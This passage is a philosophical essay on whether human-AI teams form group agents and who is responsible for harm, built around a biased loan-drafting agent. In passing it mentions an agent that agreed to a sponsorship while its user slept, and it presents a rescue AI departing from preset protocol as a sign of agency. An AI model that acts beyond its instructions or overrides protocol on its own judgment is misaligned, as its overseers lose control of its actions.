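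Team reasoning stops working when two outcomes are equally good. If Low–Low also paid 2 each, "What should we do?" would have no single answer, and the partners would have to talk or look for an option that stood out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models coordinate without talking. It used questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. No answer to these questions is better than another, and players succeed by giving the same answer as an unseen partner. The models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, because they tended to miss answers that stood out for cultural reasons.

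Longer reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly shuffled list. But when Aharon and colleagues asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat people on both sets of questions. The change of prompt is unlikely to have made the models members of anyone's group, so success at matching a partner is poor evidence of membership.

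### Planning as a team with a robot

Hakli extends team reasoning from single choices to whole plans. In many existing methods, each agent first makes its own plan, and the agents then adjust their plans until they fit together. Hakli calls this I-mode planning. In we-mode planning, the agents first look for the best plan for the group, as if they were a single agent. Each agent then plans its own part and carries it out, while watching the others and helping if necessary.

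Suppose a human and a robot are building a tower and each would rather save effort. Each gets 4 points for waiting while the other places the next brick, 1 for placing it while the other waits, 2 if both wait, and 0 if both reach for it. Waiting is better for each whatever the other does, so both wait and the tower gets no higher.

Now suppose they care only about the team's result. The best outcome is for the human, who is closer, to take the brick, and the next best is for the robot to take it. Neither is tempted to wait anymore, but there are two equilibria, as in Hi-Lo. If they reason as a team, the human takes the brick and the robot waits. If the human then has trouble placing it, the robot can recalculate and find that steadying the tower is now better for the team than waiting.

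The method requires the human and the robot to have a shared goal and be able to put private goals aside. To reach the same plan without discussing it, they also need a shared way of evaluating plans that both of them know. Each must be able to observe the other's actions to notice any departure from the plan. If two plans tie, or the partners search for plans in different ways, they will usually have to communicate. Hakli outlines the method and leaves testing to later work.

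Robots can use we-mode reasoning with people in two ways. The humans and robots can form a real group and decide together how to choose plans. Or the robot can simulate such a group, using an evaluation function that its programmers supplied. It predicts which plan the group would choose and adjusts the function if the human does something else.

The loan agent could easily do the latter. Suppose the bank has it rank plans by how many files the team finishes in an hour. The top-ranked plan may then have the agent draft every decision and the officer sign without reading. The agent could find this plan, do its part perfectly and even help the officer by shortening its summaries. The unfair refusals would not affect the ranking. Hakli allows the evaluation to include social norms and people's comfort, so the bank could have chosen a better evaluation function, but the agent would have followed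 either one.

A good evaluation function would not be enough if the team lacked important information. Hakli and colleagues argue that standard game theory and Bacharach's theory need to account more fully for how people share information before they decide. If the developer's test results never reached the officer, she could have asked "What should we do?" in good faith and still got the wrong answer.

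### When a we-mode group is responsible

Tuomela and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a well-functioning we-mode group can be responsible for its actions. They start from the view that an agent is responsible for a wrong if the act expresses the agent's own evaluative judgements or commitments. A group can therefore be responsible only if it can act intentionally and has commitments of its own.

Tuomela and Mäkelä think a we-mode group meets both requirements. When its members carry out a joint intention as members, the group acts as one agent. The members have also accepted an ethos together, which contains the group's commitments. Because the ethos rules out some actions and favours others, it gives the group some control over what people do in its name. Tuomela and Mäkelä compare accepting an ethos to what the philosopher Robert Kane calls a self-forming action, a free choice by which a person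 shapes their own character. Kane thinks people can be responsible for acts that flow from a character they formed in this way. Tuomela and Mäkelä think a group can be responsible in much the same way for acts that flow from an ethos it formed itself.

Tuomela and Mäkelä don't claim that the group has a mind like a person's. It has no feelings, and people, mainly its members, attribute goals and views to it. When the members act for the group, their own attitudes are like those of an actor playing a part. Tuomela and Mäkelä concede that such a group fails a strict classical test of responsibility, which requires the same agent to form the intention and make the bodily movements, but they reply that this test was meant only for individuals.

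If a we-mode group is to blame, its members are normally also jointly to blame as members, and each is partly responsible for what the others did in that role. They also remain privately responsible for their own actions. A member who had no direct part in the wrong and publicly opposed it beforehand can escape at least some of the blame. If a commander forces a whole army unit to obey, the commander may be the only one fully responsible as a member of the group, although the soldiers still have some private responsibility.

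Companies fit this account less well. Employees choose neither the ethos nor their managers, so Tuomela and Mäkelä think a company can at best approximate a we-mode group. Managers are responsible for what the people below them do, but those people answer to their managers only for their own tasks. On this view, the bank's manager shares responsibility for the refusals the officer signs, but the officer does not share responsibility for the quota.

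A group's ethos can also be bad. *Group Morality and Moral Groups. Ethical Aspects of the Tuomelian We-mode* notes Tuomela's point that criminals can follow the "group morality" of their gang without behaving morally. So having an ethos doesn't show that a group can respond to moral reasons. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* finds that we-mode theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to whether all of their group agents are fit to have moral duties. Tuomela and Mäkelä could reply that the human members supply the moral understanding, since the gang's members know that robbery is wrong. This reply works quite well for a gang, but less well for a group in which machines do most of the thinking.

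### Can a machine accept an ethos?

*Robots in Groups* raises the question of whether robots could take a full part in we-mode action through team reasoning. Even if they could, planning by Hakli's method would not be enough to make a mixed team responsible as a group on Tuomela and Mäkelä's argument. Their argument requires the members to have accepted the ethos, because otherwise the group's acts would not express commitments of its own. Hakli's method only requires the partners to share a way of evaluating plans, and Hakli explicitly allows this to come from an external source.

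The AI agent can arguably accept an ethos. When an officer accepts a policy she privately dislikes, she holds it fixed in her reasoning for the bank rather than expressing a feeling or a belief. An agent that checks every draft against the same policy seems to do this too. If members' attitudes are like an actor's, a language model that can stay in a role for hours seems well qualified to hold them.

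However, an actor is a person who agreed to play a role and can walk off the stage. Tuomela and Mäkelä rely on this when they explain why members are responsible. They argue that members can act for a group only as sentient and morally sensitive human beings, even while they play their roles. The loan agent probably doesn't meet this condition. If the bank replaced a fair policy with an unfair one, the agent might apply the new policy just as reliably. An agent that refused would be a better candidate for membership, although it might only be following a rule that the developer had given it earlier.

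The officer did not write the bank's policy either, and may have accepted it only for the salary. But she can quit, whereas the agent has no comparable way to leave. Tuomela and Mäkelä treat the possibility of leaving as one thing that can make a company resemble a we-mode group.

Suppose an officer acts in the we-mode with an agent that only computes. She thinks of the two of them as "we", works out what they should do and does her part. On Searle's view, she can have this we-intention even if the agent has none. But if she and the agent are the whole team, she has nobody to be collectively committed with, so there is no we-mode group to blame. If her manager and the other officers share the ethos, there may be a group, but the agent still doesn't belong to it. Tuomela and Mäkelä say that people a company hires for a particular task, without giving them a position, are more like its tools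 than its members, and the agent has at most that status.

Her way of thinking may still affect what she does. Hakli counts it as an advantage of team reasoning that people can presuppose that their partners will do their parts. For the officer, this is a reason to sign without checking. If a human colleague had written the drafts, she could say she trusted someone who had committed to doing them properly, and some of the blame might pass to that colleague. The agent made no such commitment, so she needs some other ground for relying on it, such as an assurance from the bank that it had tested the drafts. An officer who thought of the agent as something she steers would not have a we-intention, but she might realize sooner that the checking was up to her.

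Suppose instead that the lending unit has accepted an ethos of treating applicants equally, but the developer, without telling anyone, trained the agent only to keep defaults low. Tuomela and Mäkelä hold that a member who intentionally acts against the ethos is not acting as a member, so the act is not strictly the group's, even if outsiders blame the group for it. This doesn't describe the agent, which never accepted the ethos. But its drafts don't express the unit's commitments either, so the unit is not to blame for them in the way it would be if it had decided to exclude these applicants.

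The unit could still be to blame in other ways. Tuomela and Mäkelä's account also covers harm that a group did not intend but reasonably ought to have foreseen, harm it caused through negligence, and harm by dissident members that it could and should have prevented. An officer signed all two hundred refusals, and the unit could have compared approval rates across groups of applicants at any time. If its members made that comparison, saw the pattern and kept the agent running unchanged, they would find it hard to maintain that they had never accepted the agent's goal.

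## Group agency: when a team becomes an agent itself

Most bank employees have never accepted their bank's ethos in Tuomela's sense. They apply its lending policy because that is their job, and some do not know the policy's purpose. Yet economists explain what banks do by their goals and their beliefs about the market. Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency takes these explanations literally. It requires less of the members than Tuomela's theory does and more of the organisation, so it may accommodate an AI system more easily than theories built on commitment or acceptance. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's version the most systematic recent account of collectives as agents.

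### What makes something an agent

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, starts from a definition of agency that is not made to fit groups. An agent has:

- representational states, which encode how things are
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be
- a capacity to act on its surroundings, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its representations.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get it meets all three conditions. So do many animals and some robots. List accepts that we can interpret even a thermostat this way.

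In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) sets a slightly stricter condition for agency. An agent must be able to pursue a goal across different situations, an ability Pettit calls purposive flexibility. A robot that stands fallen bottles upright, whatever their size, shape and position, meets this condition. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it isn't an agent because it copes with hardly any variation in its circumstances.

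Crowds usually lack group agency. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly and may well share an intention, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had all been out hiking and the child was stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what helpful individuals would come up with. A company or a church, however, has what Pettit describes as a plan for making plans, meaning procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these continue to work when the staff change.

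List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise denies that workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate on a public good, automatically form a group agent. So even if the loan officer and the AI agent share an intention, they may not form a group agent.

Some philosophers think all talk of group attitudes is shorthand for talk of members' attitudes. Anthony Quinton held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. List replies that our best theories of firms and states explain their behaviour by ascribing goals and beliefs to them. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is also why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields.

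This argument depends on whether we need the group in the explanation. If the group's judgement were always the judgement of most members, Quinton would be right and we could leave the group out. List and Pettit's main evidence that the two can differ comes from a puzzle about voting.

### Three votes on one loan

Suppose the bank sets up a panel of two officers and an AI system. A loan requires sufficient income and genuine documents, and everyone on the panel accepts this.

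| | Income sufficient? | Documents genuine? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes directly on the loan, it refuses by two to one. But a majority has also accepted each of the two conditions for approval, so the panel could not consistently name a condition the applicant had failed. A premise-based rule avoids this inconsistency by having the panel vote only on the conditions and draw the conclusion from them, but the panel then approves a loan that two of its three members would refuse. This conflict between following the members' verdicts on the loan and staying consistent with the panel's judgements about the conditions is called the discursive dilemma.

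A group can even make a decision that every member would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three colleagues who will take the train from an airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails a different condition, so each condition still has the support of two of them. If the group uses a premise-based rule, voting on each condition separately, it takes the train.

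On a second loan file, Officer A again says yes to both questions, but Officer B and the AI system both think that the income is too low and the documents are genuine. As before, one member would approve the loan and two would refuse it, but the premise-based rule now leads to a refusal because the majority thinks the income is too low. The panel therefore decides the two loans differently, even though each member's verdict is the same on both.

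Someone who knew what each member thought about the loan could not work out the panel's decision without also knowing the members' views on the conditions and the rule for combining those views. According to List, formal results show that this point applies well beyond the example. For a group to be rational, its judgement on an issue generally can't depend only on what its members think about that issue, even though their views on all the issues together determine it. Quinton's translation therefore fails for groups that reason in this way.

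Saying that such a group has a mind is a further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that the members may follow the premise-based rule because each of them intends to keep the group consistent. Those intentions would then explain the result without a group mind. Members can also vote strategically. Officer B, who wants the first loan refused, can get that result by voting that the income is too low, even though she believes it is sufficient. We would then have to cite her tactics to explain the panel's "judgement" about income.

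The dilemma shows that a group's judgements can differ from its members' judgements, including when one of the votes comes from a machine. It doesn't show that the AI system is a member of the group, because a coin toss could supply the third yes or no that the calculation needs. It also doesn't show that the panel is an agent. If the panel can only vote on two questions about whichever files arrive, it has very little purposive flexibility.

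### Members and components

Pettit's theory does require one thing of members, which he calls acquiescence. They must go along with the part the organisation gives them and accept that others will play theirs. They need not do this gladly, or even have a decent alternative. A worker who takes a factory job to avoid starving is still a member of the company, as long as the worker foresees that following instructions will contribute to what the company does.

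An AI agent comes closer to meeting this condition than Gilbert's or Tuomela's, because this one doesn't require it to owe anyone anything or accept an ethos. If its instructions explain that its drafts become the bank's decisions, it may represent what it is contributing to. Whether it contributes knowingly depends on the same disputes about its mind that arose for joint intention. Pettit defines group agency as something human beings exercise together and does not discuss AI members. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. The announcement, PhilEvents' *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, still listed whether AI systems could be members of group agents as a question.

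Whether AI systems are members of a group agent may matter less than it seems. Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as group agents, although the insects do their parts more or less mechanically and don't acquiesce in anything. If he is right, a bank could be an agent with AI systems among its working parts, even if those systems are not members.

### Being fit to be held responsible

An ant colony may be an agent, but nobody blames it for ruining a picnic. List and Pettit add three conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible:

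1. It faces a morally significant choice.
2. It can understand what is at stake, and has access to the evidence it needs to judge its options.
3. It has the control required to choose between them.

In List's later version, the conditions are moral agency, relevant information and free choice. They are close to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's conditions for blame, and List argues that well-organised groups can meet them. He shows why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List warns against concluding from this alone that the company was responsible. A hurricane can also do terrible damage for which no person is to blame, but that doesn't make the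 hurricane responsible. We have to show that the company was the kind of thing that can be held responsible.

Moral understanding is the hardest condition to show. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, through which they can judge that a practice is wrong and stop it. Outsiders can challenge a company with moral reasons and expect an answer, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". List rejects the objection that only the people inside are conversable. He argues that it doesn't matter how an organisation responds to reasons, as long as it does so as a whole. He thinks AI systems could in principle meet the conditions too.

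The lending panel shows how a group can be unable to make a moral judgement that its members can make. Both officers may realise that the bank treats a protected group unfairly. But the panel votes only on income and documents, so its rules give neither officer a way to make this the panel's judgement. If the bank added a question about whether similar applicants had been treated alike, the panel could at least form a view on fairness.

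### Functional hybrid collective agents

List's conditions concern what the whole group does, while *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (*Philosophies*, 2025) focuses on how the human and machine parts fit together. It uses the same three criteria to determine whether the parts have collective intentionality and whether they form a real collective agent.

Goal alignment includes keeping to ethical norms, but the AI doesn't have to understand them. The article compares demanding such understanding to expecting a calculator to appreciate the beauty of a formula. Functional complementarity means each side contributes something the other can't. In medicine, for instance, the doctor understands the patient's circumstances while the AI finds patterns in large numbers of scans. Stable interactivity means the human and the AI keep adjusting to each other and can recover from errors.

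The article calls a system that meets these criteria a functional hybrid collective agent. It differs from a set of trading programs that exchange data without a common goal, since the set as a whole isn't an agent, and from a human body, since the cells aren't agents. In a hybrid collective agent, the people remain agents and keep control over the system's goals. In the article's example, drones and human operators working on a flood rescue must choose between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire. The AI may depart from the preset protocol and put evacuation first, which the article takes as a sign of agency because the system is serving its goal and not just following its rules. Pettit's purposive flexibility is a similar idea.

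One objection, called "cognitive bloat," is that the criteria seem to let in mere tools. A scholar who writes a paper with constant help from Google and Wikipedia relies on them for things she can't do herself. If a useful contribution to thinking is enough, Google's servers become part of her mind while she works, which the article agrees is absurd.

Robert Rupert had argued that a notebook is nothing like human memory, since writing a new entry doesn't make the old ones harder to recall. The article replies in part that an AI system, unlike a notebook, changes in response to its user and changes the user's thinking in return. This doesn't solve the problem, because a search engine also learns from what people click on.

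The article's other reply is to raise the standard. A component must be inseparable from the way the system processes information, and indispensable to it. The human and machine processes must be in continuous two-way feedback, which the article calls strong equivalence. Processes that only produce similar outputs side by side have weak equivalence. The stricter standard excludes Wikipedia, but it may also exclude most real teams. The article's own case of medical diagnosis fails it, supposedly because the AI can't understand a patient's emotions or background. This is a strange reason, since a lack of empathy is little evidence of how closely the doctor and the AI work together. The article acknowledges that strong equivalence is still hard to measure.

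Another objection is that AI lacks practical reason, the human capacity to act on values, context and lived experience. Critics conclude that a person working with an AI system is only using a tool. In their example, a sentencing program can process precedents and calculate risks, but it can't grasp the weight of a defendant's remorse. The article replies that human judges also rely on inference and rules of thumb to tell whether remorse is sincere, and are sometimes biased. It adds that parts of a collective agent don't need to understand each other as people do. A radiologist learns when to trust the AI's confidence levels, the AI improves through her feedback, and this is enough for them to act as a unit.

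This is a fairly convincing defence of agency, and the beehive example supports it. It is less helpful for explaining responsibility, because something in the system must still be able to respond to moral reasons. The article assigns that task to the humans, who need enough time and authority to do it, and an officer who signs sixty drafts an hour can contribute very little practical reasoning.

Goal alignment is too strict a test for group agency, as it was for joint intention. List points out that the members of a group agent can disagree deeply and fight over its aims, provided that we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. Many companies are like this. Meeting all three criteria is also not enough for agency, since the parts of a clock can be aligned, complementary and stable without the clock having any goals of its own. The criteria are better read as advice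 on building an effective mixed team than as a test of whether the team is an agent.

### Three teams

The simplest case is a loan officer who enters an applicant's details into a scoring program, reads the score and makes a decision. This pair is not a group agent, because all of its goals are hers. If the bank began lending to farmers, the pair would do whatever she decided. List suggests that some AI systems with limited capacities are best viewed as advanced tools. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) asks how AI "cognitive extenders" affect their users' status as moral agents, which suggests that the program could also be seen as an extension of the officer's own thinking. On that view, the officer would be an individual agent with better equipment, and the pair would still not be a group agent.

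The loan team is a harder case. It may meet List's three conditions if a thermostat can, since it takes in facts about applicants, works towards clearing the queue and issues decisions. But we can explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent, and the case for taking group agents seriously was that we can't do this for them. The AI agent drafts each decision, and the officer signs it without reading it because of the manager's quota. Unlike the panel, the team has no rule for combining two judgements, because the decision is officially the officer's alone and in practice she signs whatever the AI agent drafts. If an unfamiliar kind of application arrived, the team would have to wait for the manager's instructions.

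So the loan team is not a group agent, although it is part of one, the bank. It also doesn't meet the article's criteria of goal alignment and stable interactivity. The bank could make the team more like an agent by giving it a lasting goal of lending fairly, a procedure for settling disagreements and the authority to change its own checks. We could then expect the team's decision on an unfamiliar application not to depend on who was managing it.

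In a final example, AI agents permanently hold a lender's posts of underwriter, fraud analyst and pricing manager, while people sit on the board and run compliance. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox imagines a similar future for Boeing, with AI engineers, managers and quality inspectors. The lender is a group agent because it has goals and ways of forming judgements, can work out how to respond when interest rates change, and would carry on if it replaced any one of its models or directors.

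Someone could object that the real group agent consists only of the humans, and that the AI agents are their equipment. Storrs-Fox replies that the left-handed employees of a company probably don't form a group agent, because they coordinate only as part of the whole company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't change that.

The lending panel supports this answer. Without the AI system's votes, the officers agree about the income but split one to one on the documents, so the panel has no majority verdict. When a company's procedures rely on AI judgements in this way, we can't find out what the company thinks by asking only its human staff. The case for it is weaker when a company's board makes all the decisions and uses AI agents only to carry them out, because the board may then be a group agent by itself.

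An AI agent in a standing role is still not much like a human employee. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) says that groups of AI agents are only partly analogous to human organisations, and notes that a reviewer agent's professional behaviour doesn't come from belonging to a profession. Professional conscience might lead a human fraud analyst to refuse to follow an unfair policy, even if no procedure required the refusal. If the lender replaces that analyst with an AI agent, the lender remains a group agent but may lose one way of noticing that it is doing wrong.

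## Whether an AI member can itself be blamed

A human fraud analyst who knowingly applied an unfair policy would be to blame along with the lender that employed her. If an AI agent takes over her job and applies the same policy, the lender may still be blameworthy, but most philosophers deny that the agent is. Some of their reasons apply to any machine, however capable, while others apply only to machines that lack certain abilities, which engineers might one day give them.

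### The parallel with companies

List argues that an AI system could be responsible in much the same way as a company. His 2021 argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some organised groups and some AI systems are agents, distinct from the people who made or run them.
2. Those people are not automatically responsible for everything such an agent does.
3. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets the conditions of moral agency, information and control.
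4. Some companies meet these conditions, so an agent doesn't need a human body or brain to meet them.
5. An AI system that met them would therefore be fit to be held responsible too.

List thinks people are responsible for an AI system's act only so far as they played a relevant role, such as knowingly operating the system, authorising its use or designing it. He doesn't think all the responsibility must be theirs just because people design, own and operate AI systems. He points out that parents have an enormous influence on who their children become, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults.

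The company example supports less than it seems to, because every company that can respond to moral reasons has people in it who can do so, and the company may get this ability from them. An AI system has no human members to get it from. List's reply is that a machine might respond to moral reasons through some other mechanism. That is a fair answer to the claim that responsible machines are impossible in principle, but we still have no example of a responsible agent that neither is a human being nor contains any.

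List did not claim in 2021 that any existing system met his conditions, but it has since become easier to argue that AI systems meet at least the condition of control. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a checklist for free will in a pragmatic sense: the system must be an intentional agent, have real alternatives and control what it does. Frank Martela builds on List's theory to argue that a language model with memory and planning units has "functional" free will (abstract in Neuroscience News). Free will of this kind isn't enough for blame, because an agent could have it without understanding that anything is wrong.

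The loan agent would also have trouble meeting the condition on information. If it saw only one application at a time and nobody gave it the developer's test results, it had no way of knowing that it wrongly rejected one group more often than others, and a human clerk in that position would have an excuse.

### Values that someone else installed

Arguments against robot responsibility are usually based on robots' lack of some capacity, such as consciousness or self-reflection. Engineers can reply that the next generation of robots will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by granting that engineers might one day build a robot with every capacity of a moral agent, including consciousness and emotions. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities.

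They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann spends twelve hours a day, seven days a week, on philosophy and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. The two no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

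On Mele's account, a value isn't authentically someone's own if they can't get rid of it and didn't make it permanent themselves. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this idea to robots. A robot may learn much that its designers never foresaw, but it won't act or even learn without an initial objective, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour. The designers chose that objective and the robot can't get rid of it, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot isn't responsible for acts that stem from it.

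Developers use rewards to shape a language model during training, but a released model usually receives none, so it may not have the reward as its goal. It still cannot get rid of the dispositions that training produced, and Hakli and Mäkelä could apply their argument to those.

A more serious difficulty is that Beth lost values she had thought through for herself, whereas a new robot never had such values. The robot is more like Suzie, a character imagined by the philosopher Michael McKenna. A god creates Suzie in an instant as a healthy thirty-year-old, with false memories of a normal life and some values that she can't shed. She can reason, control herself and resist temptation. McKenna found it natural to say that she acts freely. After all, if the god had made a baby who grew up to be exactly like her, that woman would be responsible.

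Philosophers who think history matters disagree about Suzie. McKenna himself later proposed a principle under which she is not responsible, because she never had a chance to assess her values. Mele's 1995 book covers agents that a devil creates with fixed values, and Hakli and Mäkelä draw on that passage. But a principle Mele proposed in 2019 excuses only agents who have recently lost long-standing values they were responsible for, so it doesn't cover Suzie or a newly built robot.

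### Organisations have designers too

Founders choose a company's purpose and how it makes decisions, and outsiders can change both without its consent. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, use this to test the view that responsibility depends on an agent's history. They describe four organisations and assume that all four can understand moral reasons.

| Case | What others imposed | What happened |
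|---|---|---|
| Safety | An administrator makes a committee vote on separate premises | The votes together compromise safety, which no member supports, and workers die |
| Disaster | Founders give three mining departments broad autonomy and slow communication | Their separate cost cuts cause a dam to collapse |
| Minerals | Founders set up a company to profit from making phones | It buys conflict minerals and helps fund violence |
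| Labor | The owners of an ethical clothing firm sell their shares, which obliges it to maximise profit | It turns to sweatshop labour |

Mele's 2019 principle would excuse the organisations in Safety and Labor, and McKenna's would excuse all four. Collins and de Haan find this hard to accept, since each organisation could have avoided the harm and should have seen it coming. The three options are to deny that these organisations are responsible, deny that history matters, or find better historical conditions. They prefer the last and propose two conditions.

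One view is that agents have an excuse if they did all that we could reasonably expect to avoid manipulation, but someone manipulated them anyway and this directly caused the act. Beth could hardly have prepared for her dean to brainwash her. But a company knows that others will try to influence it, and could guard against this by writing worker safety into its constitution.

The other concerns discretion. Manipulation excuses an agent if it bypassed the agent's deliberation and determined how the agent performed the act. The phone company deliberated about how to make phones, even though it did not choose its profit motive. Collins and de Haan think that the more an agent decides for itself, the more responsible it is.

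If they are right, having a designer doesn't automatically excuse an AI agent. The agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship while its user slept had plenty of discretion. The loan agent had much less discretion over its unfair rejections, because its training fixed the pattern. A system retrained to abandon its earlier standards would be closer to Beth.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, defends a sharper line between companies and machines. Courtenage compares design to covert manipulation, in which people do what they want but someone else has shaped what they want. Companies have designers too, but they consist of people whose wills are not part of the design. Board members can adopt a new environmental policy because of their own beliefs. A machine's users and developers are not parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's.

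Writers draw quite different conclusions from the fact that companies have human members. Courtenage thinks these members make a company free. Collins and de Haan see them as people who might manipulate it, and Hakli and Mäkelä think their control over the company is a reason to doubt its autonomy. So besides observing that a company has human members and a machine doesn't, we need to know what those members let the company do that a machine could not.

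Courtenage argues that humans can step outside their design. A machine that rewrites its own code still judges the changes by standards from its original design, and adding randomness doesn't help, because the designers also decided that the machine should follow the random result. But Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, as with a robot that has the general goal of making humans happy and must work out for itself how to do so. General-purpose AI agents can do a similarly wide range of things, but their developers deliberately train them towards certain values, so the range of their tasks doesn't show that their design is weak.

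### Is human upbringing different?

People, too, judge their values by standards they got from somewhere. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing may determine a person's character, but they think the kind of determination matters. They imagine a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and eventually gives up nearly everything he believed in to become a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can even imagine this story with a robot as its hero.

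The story shows that some people can shed the values they grew up with, but not that responsibility requires this ability. A mother may be unable to stop loving her child, but she is still responsible if she lies to the police to protect him. Susan Wolf, whom Gogoshin cites in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), similarly argued that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for being kind. Gogoshin also describes praise and blame as a way people program one another, though only weakly, since a person can still change course.

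Collins and de Haan say that parents lack a designer's power over their children. This is true, but the developers of trained systems don't have complete power either. The loan agent could have picked up its bias from old lending records without anyone at its developer choosing it. Training gives developers far more control than parents have, and a child meets many influences that no parent selected. These look like differences of degree, and it would be strange if they alone settled whether an AI can be blamed, especially one that could examine its values and reject some of them.

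### Reflexive autonomy

Erskine's 2024 paper on international relations, *AI and the future of IR*, centers on whether machines can be moral agents. It distinguishes three kinds of moral agent: "flesh-and-blood" agents, or individual people; "institutional" agents, such as states and companies; and "synthetic" agents, which would be machines and were still hypothetical when Erskine wrote.

Erskine doesn't require a moral agent to have consciousness or emotion, since institutions have neither. But it must have reflexive autonomy, meaning that it can evaluate and revise the code that guides it and act for reasons of its own. Machines lack this. The Phalanx, a naval missile system, can find, track and destroy a target without human help, but this is autonomy in a very weak sense. Until a machine has reflexive autonomy, its plans remain those of its engineers and operators.

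The requirement is too strict if read literally, because people can't rewrite their brains. Erskine, following Onora O'Neill, emphasises how limited human reasoning and independence are, which suggests a modest threshold. A fairer test would be whether an agent can recognise that one of its goals is wrong and stop acting on it. An AI agent can easily write a paragraph criticising its instructions, so to pass this test, its criticism would have to reliably change what it does.

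### What recent work has found about current models

Erskine said the verdict on machines would need to be reassessed as they developed, and researchers have since tested much more capable systems. The results are mixed, partly because the tests measure different abilities.

Kilov, Hendy and Yanik Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several language models were significantly worse than people at picking out morally important facts from among irrelevant details. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, first without distractions and then with distractions such as an unrelated story or chat history. The distractions often changed how many morally relevant features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much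 the same.

The study measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. It relies on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that the model's answers to the clean cases are good. Still, the study weakens the claim that current models can't identify which facts matter morally.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested whether models act on those facts by putting nine leading models in charge of simulated decisions. In one scenario, an agent detects a chemical leak. It has been instructed to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act at once. The researchers raised the stakes in five steps, up to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and worded each version in five ways. They ran 10,500 trials per model across this scenario and two others.

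They graded the agents on whether their choices stayed the same when only the wording changed and moved consistently in one direction as the stakes rose, not on which defensible option the agents chose. No model behaved coherently across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, a model almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points.

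A swing of that size is hard to reconcile with the intelligible pattern of sensitivity to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require of a moral agent, although people's moral judgements also vary with wording and the study did not compare the models with people. These two 2026 studies suggest that current models are better at recognising moral considerations than at being guided by them. The scenarios were scripted and ended in a single decision, so agents might do better or worse over a longer task.

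Some critics think no behavioural test could settle the question. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model's outputs are neither commitments it owns nor responses to reasons, because learned probabilities fully account for them. Keshet is right that picking at random from the likely continuations is not a choice. But the argument from probabilities may prove too much, since a complete physical account of a person's brain wouldn't show that the person never acts for reasons.

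*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the more easily checked worry that a model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, may have no stable standpoint of its own. If the loan agent can defend the bank's policy and condemn it equally fluently, neither answer is much evidence of what it would do.

Whether moral agency requires consciousness remains in dispute. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes sceptical positions, some of which hold that AI can't be a moral agent without consciousness. Courtenage replies that people blame companies, which aren't conscious. But Courtenage also holds that companies are responsible only because of their human members, who are conscious, so the example can't show that consciousness is unnecessary.

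### What blaming an AI agent would achieve

Suppose a rejected applicant blames the loan agent anyway. On one common view, to blame someone is to demand guilt, an apology and amends from them. The agent could apologize repeatedly and still reject the next qualified applicant for the same bad reason. Gogoshin accepts that a robot might perform all the right responses without feeling any guilt, which would create a "blame vacuum" and could turn the robot into a scapegoat for the people behind it.

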